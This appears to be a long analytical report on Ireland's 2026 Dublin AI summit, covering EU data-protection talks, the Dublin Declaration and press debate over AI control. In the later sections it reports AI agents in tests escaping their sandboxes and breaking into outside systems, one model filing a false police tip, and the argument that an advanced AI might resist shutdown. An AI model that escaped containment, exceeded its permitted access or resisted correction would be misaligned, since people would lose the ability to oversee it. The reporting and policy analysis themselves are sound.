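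The government's October budget included income tax cuts, higher welfare payments and help with energy bills. The council warned in response that such giveaways would entrench the state's dependence on "high-risk corporation tax". Carolan also described a fear that Ireland would become less attractive to American firms as valuable tax schemes run out by 2030. The government therefore had good reason to want these companies to stay, and it was hosting Microsoft's president eight days after the budget. Carolan did not list Apple among the companies on the agenda.

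How a weaker GDPR would protect the tax receipts is less clear. The change would apply in all 27 EU countries, so it would give Microsoft no new reason to prefer Dublin to Amsterdam. Ireland can offer a company more through lenient enforcement or a favourable tax system, so the academics' letter was more convincing on those points. However, the Irish treasury gains when companies based in Dublin earn more across Europe, and a government that relies on two taxpayers may be reluctant to annoy them.

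### Whether the summit changed the outcome

The governments removed the AI clause from the main text in June, before Ireland's term began, according to The Brussels Times. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech industry association AAVIT, reported that a group of countries led by Germany also got a planned decision on the package postponed that month to gain more time.

| Date | The clause on AI training |
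|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes it. |
| June 2026 | The governments remove it from the main text. |
| 21 September | noyb publishes a leaked Irish draft that restores it. |
| 2 October | A new Irish draft keeps it. |
| 14 October | The International AI Summit takes place. |
| 21 October | The governments agree their position, with the clause included. |

The clause had been restored before the summit and remained afterwards. Rudl also reported that the agreement on data protection matched a compromise that netzpolitik.org had described in early October. No published source shows that the summit changed any government's negotiating position, and these dates make it unlikely that the summit changed the data protection parts. Private conversations at the RDS could still affect later stages, particularly as the guest list is secret. But the companies had other ways to reach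 the negotiators, including Google's reception two weeks earlier.

The September draft is better evidence for the wider charge of bias. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, said it showed the Irish Presidency "going further than the Commission's proposals". Ireland wrote the draft, but Germany and other large countries informally supported the idea, and any chair who wants an agreement will look for wording that can win a majority. Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected but did not have enough votes to block it. The critics would have a stronger case if records of the talks showed that Ireland restored the clause before other governments asked for it, but the leaked German comments suggest that at least one large government was asking.

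### The talks by early December

On 21 October the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' common position. Rudl reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had supported the AI clause but objected to the missing impact assessment and to a rule that would stop websites from asking about cookies again for four months.

Parliament was further behind. Salla and her fellow negotiator, the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, had more than 1,500 amendments to go through and hoped to have a position by February. Salla wanted "a real deregulation agenda", while Kaljurand said there could be no compromises on data protection. On 19 November a coalition that included the French human rights league (LDH) appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel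 aux législateurs*, 2026).

Parliament's talks had paused by 7 December because of a split within Salla's own group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Trilogues cannot begin until Parliament has a position, and Ireland's Presidency ends on 31 December. Ireland drafted the governments' position, but Lithuania will hold the Presidency if the trilogues start in the first half of 2027.

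## The charge that the summit was a branding exercise

The summit had no visible effect on the talks about EU law. Several people who attended told Carolan they saw it mostly as a national branding exercise, meant to make Ireland look innovative. Her dispatch appeared on Tech Policy Press that night under the headline "Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash".

### Carolan's account from inside the RDS

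Carolan was one of the few journalists in the building. She is a fellow at Tech Policy Press, founded the campaign organisation Digital Action, and has a particular interest in corporate accountability, so she was unlikely to be easily impressed.

On the exhibition floor, she found guests mingling over coffee in compostable cups, surrounded by robots, smart glasses, quantum computing racks and tote bags with company logos. After the picket, the protesters and the security checks, she was struck by the "companionable air of professionalism".

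In the main hall at the RDS, seats surrounded the stage. The organisers had dimmed the lights and put smoke machines between oversized screens. In Carolan's view, this gave the room "all the trappings of a tech industry showcase". She also compared it to a panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard in the middle can watch every cell, although here the audience was watching the executives in the middle.

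An energetic dance routine early in the morning featured flashing lights, live drumming and a soundtrack that included U2 and Stevie Nicks. The audience, in "muted suits and sensible footwear", was apparently unmoved. The word "Riverdance" appears in the headline, but Carolan wrote "Riverdance-style" in the text. Riverdance is a particular Irish dance show with its own score, and nothing in her description shows that its company performed.

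Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission ended her opening address by referring to the Irish poet Seamus Heaney. In his poem "Digging", Heaney compares his pen to the spades that his father and grandfather used to dig potatoes and cut turf. Virkkunen drew the lesson that every generation needs its tools, and that ours will be AI. Carolan pointed out that she had left out the darker side of the poem, which deals with labour, art and violence in Irish history and describes the pen as "snug as a gun" in the poet's hand.

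The comparison is also weak because Heaney leaves farm work for a different occupation rather than taking up a better spade. He makes that choice himself, whereas the unions were worried about changes that employers would choose for their members. But Virkkunen was speaking for the Commission, and a visitor who quotes a local poet is usually just being polite to her hosts, so the speech is not much evidence of what the Irish government wanted.

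Micheál Martin's early departure is weak evidence too. He opened the event and left once Virkkunen had finished. Carolan thought the strike had "likely" called him away, which is a reasonable guess. With more than 300,000 public servants on strike, a Taoiseach might have left at that point even if he cared a great deal about AI policy.

### How far the government admitted it

Carolan wrote that "multiple attendees" had "surmised" that the summit was mostly branding. She did not name them or say how many there were, or whether they were officials, executives or journalists. An official who had helped to plan the event would be a much better source on its purpose than a guest guessing from staging such as the smoke machines. Readers who saw only the headline would have taken the attendees' guess for fact.

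When the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced the first speakers in June, Minister Peter Burke called the summit an opportunity to "showcase the strength and diversity of Ireland's AI ecosystem". Niamh Smyth's title is Minister of State for Trade Promotion, Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation, so promoting the country is part of her job. The government was open about wanting the summit to promote Ireland, and the disagreement is over whether that was its main purpose.

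Officially, the summit had a wider purpose. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union described it in advance as a "high-level platform for discussion, collaboration and strategic dialogue" on future uses of AI. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said in its priorities for the Presidency that the event would "position Europe at the forefront of applied AI and innovation". These aims did not include a law, a budget or a joint decision, so it would be unfair to call the summit a failure for not producing one.

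Smyth's speech was mainly about what governments should do to prepare. She said that AI required investment in skills, innovation, infrastructure and adoption, and that governments had "an essential role" in putting these in place. She also wanted people to enjoy the benefits without "needing to worry" about safety or harm. Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an ‘AI-ready nation’* (2026) reported the speech warmly and without criticism, and called the summit one of Europe's most significant gatherings of AI leaders and policymakers that year. The newspaper is based in Cavan, in Smyth's constituency, which may partly explain the tone.

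The press coverage was not promotional either. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) put the dangers first and included Demis Hassabis's "early warning shots" in its summary. It also reported Virkkunen's view that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust in the technology. A summit that was purely an advertisement would probably have kept such remarks off the stage. But a country that wants to be seen as serious about technology gains from hosting a frank discussion of its risks.

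### The Dublin Declaration

The results the government could cite afterwards are a better test of the charge. Carolan listed three launches: a declaration, a cabinet subcommittee on AI and a start-up incubator. Martin also announced the forum on AI in the workplace.

The Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence attracted the most attention. Niall Kitson of TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, introduced a podcast two days later by predicting that the summit would "be remembered for one thing", the declaration. In *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, Kitson (2026) counted six points of agreement on how Europe would "do" AI.

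Marie Boran examined the declaration's part on sovereignty in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* (2026), a column for the same site. The signatories of the declaration, a statement about Europe's approach to AI, pledged to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help organisations in Europe keep control of their data, expertise and AI capabilities. Smyth signed for Ireland. Italy and Spain, two of the EU's four most populous countries, did not sign, and Boran complained that the document does not explain why. They may have objected to the text, or their ministers may not have had approval in time.

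The declaration is very unlikely to be legally binding. Neither Boran nor Carolan gives a full list of signatories or mentions a deadline, a sum of money or a penalty. A declaration that ministers launch at a conference is normally a political promise. Other governments can criticise a signatory for breaking it, but no court will enforce it. The Irish constitution also generally requires the lower house of parliament to approve an international agreement that involves a charge on public funds before the agreement can bind the state.

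The two pledges that Boran quotes would be hard to enforce in any case. To know whether a government had reduced its critical dependencies, someone would first have to decide which were critical and measure them. Otherwise, a ministry that moved one email system to a European supplier could claim to have met the pledge.

Boran's main complaint was that the declaration never defines sovereignty or specifies whom Europe depends on. She thought this omission convenient for Ireland, which plainly depends on the United States. She cited KPMG's study of data centres for Burke's department, which counted 72 operational data centre buildings in Ireland. About 88% of their computing capacity is in very large "hyperscale" facilities on nine sites. KPMG lists Amazon Web Services, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of the operators. The study did not cover "national security and digital sovereignty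 risks", including those that come from foreign ownership.

Moving data to Ireland does not remove it from American jurisdiction. Boran pointed to the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets the authorities compel American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Under this law, a French hospital that keeps its records with an American company in Dublin is in much the same position as one that keeps them with that company in Virginia.

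But these buildings do not by themselves make Europe more dependent. Amazon's European customers would rely on it just as much if it had built in Frankfurt. Ireland does have a conflicting incentive, because the state gains tax revenue and jobs from companies that would lose European market share if the declaration worked. Boran accepted that Ireland had made "a rational bet" on these companies and that it had paid off. She objected to the government promising to reduce dependencies while presenting the country as "the most dependable place in Europe to depend on someone else". At the summit, Smyth both signed the declaration and introduced Microsoft's president as the keynote speaker.

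### Earlier declarations on the same subjects

In November 2025, Smyth signed the *Declaration on Digital Sovereignty* (2025) for Ireland in Berlin. It defines sovereignty as the ability of member states to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, and adds that people, businesses and institutions should be able to act independently in the digital world "without undue reliance on external actors". It is vague about who these actors are, so the Dublin drafters were following ordinary diplomatic practice when they avoided naming the United States. Their failure to define sovereignty is harder to excuse, since they could have copied the definition Ireland had already accepted.

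The government would probably answer Boran as it did at the Berlin signing, when the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said that digital sovereignty was not about "isolation or protectionism" and was compatible with open markets. On this view, Europe needs to be able to make its own decisions but can still buy from Microsoft. This position is coherent but depends on customers having a realistic alternative. Boran noted that the EU was placing its "AI factories", centres built around publicly funded supercomputers, in countries such as Finland, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Ireland was to get an "antenna", a smaller facility that complements them.

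The government had also taken up safety before the summit. Three weeks earlier, Martin endorsed a joint declaration at the United Nations General Assembly in New York that called for greater oversight of advanced AI models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). The Dublin text combined safety, trust and sovereignty in one AI document with an Irish name. This gives some support to the branding charge, although governments often repeat a commitment so that more countries will join it.

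### The Cabinet committee and the start-up incubator

The Cabinet committee on AI, which Martin was to chair, was new, but the government could have created it without a summit. The Irish Times reported on 13 October that he would take the plan to his ministers that day, and it connected the plan to the summit. The timing gave him something to announce to an international audience the next morning.

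Of the three launches, the new committee probably has the best chance of affecting Irish policy. AI involves several departments, and the committee can settle disputes among them because the head of government chairs it. It cannot regulate companies by itself, because new duties for companies would need legislation, and much AI law comes from the EU. Its value will depend on how often it meets and whether it does more than receive reports. In November a Cabinet committee was considering a paper on AI and public service reform. If that was the new committee, it had started work within a month.

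Carolan calls the start-up programme "a new startup incubator" and links to Enterprise Ireland's launch of Startup Ireland. Incubators typically give young companies advice, office space and introductions to investors, and sometimes money. She does not give the programme's budget or number of places, or say whether it is only for AI companies. Enterprise Ireland already supported Irish businesses, and a state agency needs months to design and fund a programme, so it had almost certainly decided on this one well before the summit and only announced it on 14 October.

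The dates of European AI Innovation Month, which the summit opened, had been public since April. The summit therefore largely gave the government a date to present work that officials had finished earlier. This is common at international conferences and has some practical use, because a fixed date forces departments to finish their work. Martin might have set up his committee without the summit, but perhaps not until the following year.

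### The cost and the case for promotion

Sinéad Gibney, the Social Democrats TD, asked the government about the summit's cost in a parliamentary question in late September. Carolan reported that the government replied that the state had allocated €341,000 from its budget for the Presidency. Two other state agencies contributed, but the government did not disclose how much. Carolan does not name them, but IDA Ireland is a likely candidate because it had helped to prepare the event.

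The department's €341,000 comes to about €227 for each of the 1,500 guests it expected, which is not extravagant for a conference with stage effects. But that sum was allocated before the event, so the final bill may differ, and the agencies' shares could be small or exceed the department's. Without those two figures, nobody outside government can say what the summit cost the public. Disclosing them would be easy, and it would matter more if the event was mainly promotional, because taxpayers could then compare its cost with that of other ways of attracting investment.

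Business groups had practical reasons to welcome that kind of promotion. In August, Dublin Chamber's *Ireland to launch European AI Innovation Month in Dublin* (2026) told its members that the summit would focus on moving AI from research into applications that benefit businesses, public services and the wider economy. An exhibition hall full of possible customers is useful to a small software firm even if nobody signs a declaration.

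Five days after the summit, the Irish Times opinion article *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks* (2026) gave a broader case for courting the industry. It described IDA Ireland's role as working with the 1,800 multinationals already in the country to expand, and attracting "the next generation of AI investment". If that is the right strategy, branding is a legitimate use of public money. A summit that helped bring in even one substantial employer could repay €341,000 fairly quickly.

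The article gave Anthropic as its example of such an employer. The company planned to create 200 jobs in Ireland in engineering, operations, sales and compliance. It announced the jobs in March, seven months before its executives appeared at the RDS.

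## The Irish Times editorial and the question of control

Unions, campaigners and privacy groups criticised what companies and governments were choosing to do with AI. On the day of the summit, The Irish Times (2026) published an editorial headlined "who controls the machines?". In its summary, the newspaper said that the technology's acceleration raised "real, serious and potentially existential" questions.

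The headline could refer to political control, meaning whether companies or governments decide how AI develops, or to technical control, meaning whether anyone can reliably make an advanced AI system do what its operators want and stop when told. The word "existential" suggests that the paper had at least technical control in mind. The two are connected, since a government that cannot inspect a model has to take its developer's word that the model is under control.

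### What "existential" means

In the debate about AI, "existential threat" usually means a danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its ability to decide its own future, though in ordinary English the phrase can also describe a threat to a business.

The argument is that developers train a model on examples and rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully check what it has learned to pursue. A mistake is manageable while people can still correct the model or switch it off. But a system that was much better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion might be able to stop them, leaving them no second chance to get it right. It might also have a reason to, because it could not achieve whatever it was pursuing if it were switched off.

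This fear had become prominent in the weeks before the summit. UnHerd (2026), a British opinion site, reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". The day before, the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent systems. The campaign group ControlAI, which drafted the bill, claimed that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10 to 25%. Such figures are personal judgments, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

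The UnHerd article was sceptical and pointed out that humans had already survived famines, plagues and ice ages. This is some evidence that the species is hard to kill, but unlike an ice age, an AI could look for ways around people's defences.

The worry about losing control of AI differs from the others that critics raised in Dublin. When an employer replaces a clerk with software, a data centre raises a household's electricity bill or an army uses AI to choose targets, the system may be working as its owner intends while it harms someone else. A company that loses control of a system is in danger too, so it has a motive to be careful, though it may still hurry if it expects a rival to build a similar system first. Statisticians can count jobs and gigawatt hours, but nobody can measure how close a loss of control is, so people argue from small incidents about what larger ones might be like.

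### The incidents that the speakers meant

Demis Hassabis made that kind of argument at the summit when he spoke of "early warning shots". He said "the incidents aren't that major" so far, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026).

According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had got past the controls separating them from the internet. The agents then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and accessed a limited amount of private data.

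Anthropic reported three similar cases the same month. Claude models had reached the internet from an outside contractor's test environment and entered three organisations' real systems without permission. Anthropic found the cases when it reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests, so apparently nobody had noticed them at the time.

Four days before the summit, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police web page that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, with instructions that ruled out some actions but did not mention submitting forms. The website's spam filter blocked the tip, so the police did not act on it.

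These cases support Hassabis's view that the damage so far was limited, but the reasons it was limited are less reassuring. In Philadelphia, the police force's spam filter prevented the harm, and Anthropic's instructions had left a gap. All these models were also undergoing tests, which are supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before it can hurt anyone. Hassabis's suggestion that developers test new models without an internet connection would directly address the risk of harm during testing.

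Some readers disliked the idea of machines going "rogue". The Irish Times (2026) printed the view that large language models are machines, "not some sort of disobedient animal", above its letters page of 19 September, *AI acceleration*. This is a fair objection to the vocabulary, but a machine can break into a computer network without feeling rebellious, and the network's owner has the same problem either way.

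Hassabis had a commercial interest in the subject, as the reports from Dublin named incidents at his competitors and none at Google. But he had raised it before the summit, calling AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in a July interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### Virkkunen and the Commission's inquiry

Michael McGrath, the Irish commissioner, shared Henna Virkkunen's concern that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust. He said that people and businesses that lost trust in AI would stop using it, and it would never reach its full potential, Yicai reported.

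Losing public trust is a real risk for an industry that wants customers, and it was a fitting concern for a summit about competitiveness. But it is a much smaller risk than the one in the editorial. Europe loses some economic growth if people stop trusting and using AI. The existential worry is greater when people trust the systems and give them more to do.

Virkkunen did have enforcement to report. The Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report. The office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Other major developers had also received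 requests, so the office may have been conducting a general round of requests as well as asking about these incidents.

The Commission's demand was public before the summit. The German news agency dpa-AFX had reported it by 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Virkkunen said that day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

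*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, however, that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered these cases. One probable difficulty is that the Act mainly governs systems that companies put on the European market, whereas these models misbehaved during tests. If the Act applies, a company that has broken it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Otherwise, EU law has a gap at the testing stage, where the known incidents happened.

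### How the newspaper's position moved

The Irish Times had been much more relaxed about these dangers a year earlier, but in March 2023, under the headline "time to pause", it was worried enough to support an open letter asking developers to stop work on "giant" AI systems for six months. The signatories wanted governments to step in if researchers would not stop voluntarily, and the paper agreed, because an industry driven by commercial imperatives "cannot be trusted to self-regulate".

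By November, after the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, the Irish Times had become more cautious. Its editorial described challenges "from the urgent to the existential". The urgent ones included the possible loss of millions of jobs and fake material that could mislead voters. The existential one was a threat to "the future of humankind", which the editorial said people must take seriously. It mentioned calls for a pause but did not repeat the paper's own support for one. It also reported a suspicion, which could have been raised about Smith and Hassabis in Dublin too, that large companies were exaggerating safety problems to hold off new competitors.

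In February 2025, after the Paris summit, The Irish Times (2025) was still complaining that a "tech arms race trumps safety". But that August, its article "the clock is ticking" listed "science-fiction visions of superintelligent machines destroying the human race" among the sweeping and often speculative claims about AI. The Irish Times was more worried that Ireland would become "an observer, not a leader". The article also mentioned the government's plan for a summit and warned that preparing the country would take far more than "offices, observatories and summits".

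The Irish Times had changed its position again by April 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software, to about 40 technology companies. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre told an Oireachtas committee that it had reviewed the technical material Anthropic published. According to the editorial "self-regulation is a dangerous myth" (The Irish Times, 2026), regulators across the EU had seen that material but had no wider involvement. The editorial compared this with the light regulation of banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and said many people thought the risks of AI were far greater.

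On 17 September, four weeks before the summit, The Irish Times (2026) repeated its old headline almost word for word: "time for a pause". It called for international agreement on regulation, arguing that the industry could not set its own rules. The photograph showed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had also called for a slowdown.

The Irish Times went from "science-fiction visions" to "potentially existential" in 14 months. The editorials are unsigned, so different writers may explain part of the change, but events in between could also reasonably have changed one person's mind. In August 2025 a sceptic could say that nobody had seen an AI system escape from a test and attack another company. The incidents since then do not prove that extinction is likely, but they removed that reason for dismissing the subject. The paper's distrust of self-regulation was the same in 2026 as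 in 2023.

### What governments were doing about control

Micheál Martin had already put his name to a warning of this kind. The declaration he endorsed at the United Nations in September is called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", frontier models being the most advanced ones. Its authors wrote that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. NewsIreland.EU printed the full text, which makes three requests:

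- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

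The proposed institution is the most ambitious of these. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, and a model that reached it would trigger a meeting. The institution would need to test models itself or rely on somebody who could, so companies would have to let inspectors in.

Norway and Finland probably led the initiative, since their leaders' names come first and the Finnish government published the text on its website. The initial list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It included eight EU member states, among them Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, but not France, the United States or China. Most of the companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so an institution without those two governments would have few of the important laboratories to inspect.

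The September declaration commits its signatories to very little, since they only asked UN members to explore the idea. Still, it was stronger on this subject than anything reported from the Dublin Declaration three weeks later. In Dublin, Virkkunen repeated word for word its statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The Irish Times reported that Martin asked critics to focus on the positives, a request a little at odds with a text about "serious risks". He was not contradicting himself, because the September text also praised AI's potential, but a critic could fairly have cited it in reply.

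Hassabis, too, called at the summit for an international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely, according to ABC Color's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). He proposed a certification process that would be proportionate to the risks and could change quickly as the technology did, and said the industry could learn from biology and nuclear power.

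A nuclear operator generally has to satisfy a regulator before starting a reactor, and international inspectors track nuclear material. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. The comparison is useful for licensing but weaker for inspection, because uranium is scarce, while a trained model is a file that people can copy.

His July plan was more specific. Axios reported that he wanted an industry-funded watchdog, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government. It could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. This might be easier to set up than a UN institution because only one government would have to agree, but it would leave Ireland and the rest of Europe with little say. Hassabis did not sign a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar restrictions, according to InternetUA's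 *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

The US government preferred voluntary commitments, such as the White House's safety accord with six American companies. The Irish Times had written in its April editorial that the White House took this approach because it accepted the companies' argument that they understood the industry best and that anything beyond self-regulation would hold it back. A voluntary accord can start quickly because it doesn't have to wait for a legislature, and it covers companies that a European declaration cannot reach. But a company can normally leave without a penalty, and is most likely to want to when safety becomes expensive.

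Brad Smith of Microsoft therefore seems to have gone further than the US government when he told the summit that "no company or technology should be above the law", as The News International reported. European officials had not given up on US cooperation. In late November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels was hoping for a global deal on AI after the US midterm elections.

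### The question's place in the programme

The summit's published outline had no strand on safety or control, and it mentioned trustworthy governance only "as a competitiveness advantage". The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union listed agentic AI as something to showcase, though such agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

Even so, at least four speakers raised the subject: Hassabis, Smith, Virkkunen and McGrath. They made up a small part of the agenda but were among the most prominent people there, and their warnings led much of the foreign coverage. The summit did not ignore the dangers of AI, but critics could accurately complain that everyone known to have discussed them either sold AI systems or belonged to the Commission, which was promoting their use.

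The organisers could easily have found an independent expert. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher at Cambridge, has worked on existential risks for many years, and by November he was chairing the AI Act's scientific panel, as Uuk mentions.

The protesters do not seem to have filled this gap. Neither Carolan nor the other press reports of the day mention a group that campaigns about losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes Uuk's newsletter, but there is no sign that it protested in Dublin. Campaigners on this issue may have thought a trade-minded conference was a poor target, or been busy with legislatures, as ControlAI was in London.

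The question of control was more prominent when EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November. They met partly to discuss how to strengthen Europe's AI industry, and according to Stanciuc, their plan for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, had stalled. But they also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who has no AI company to promote. He warned that humanity could be "toast" if it could not control the technology (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*).
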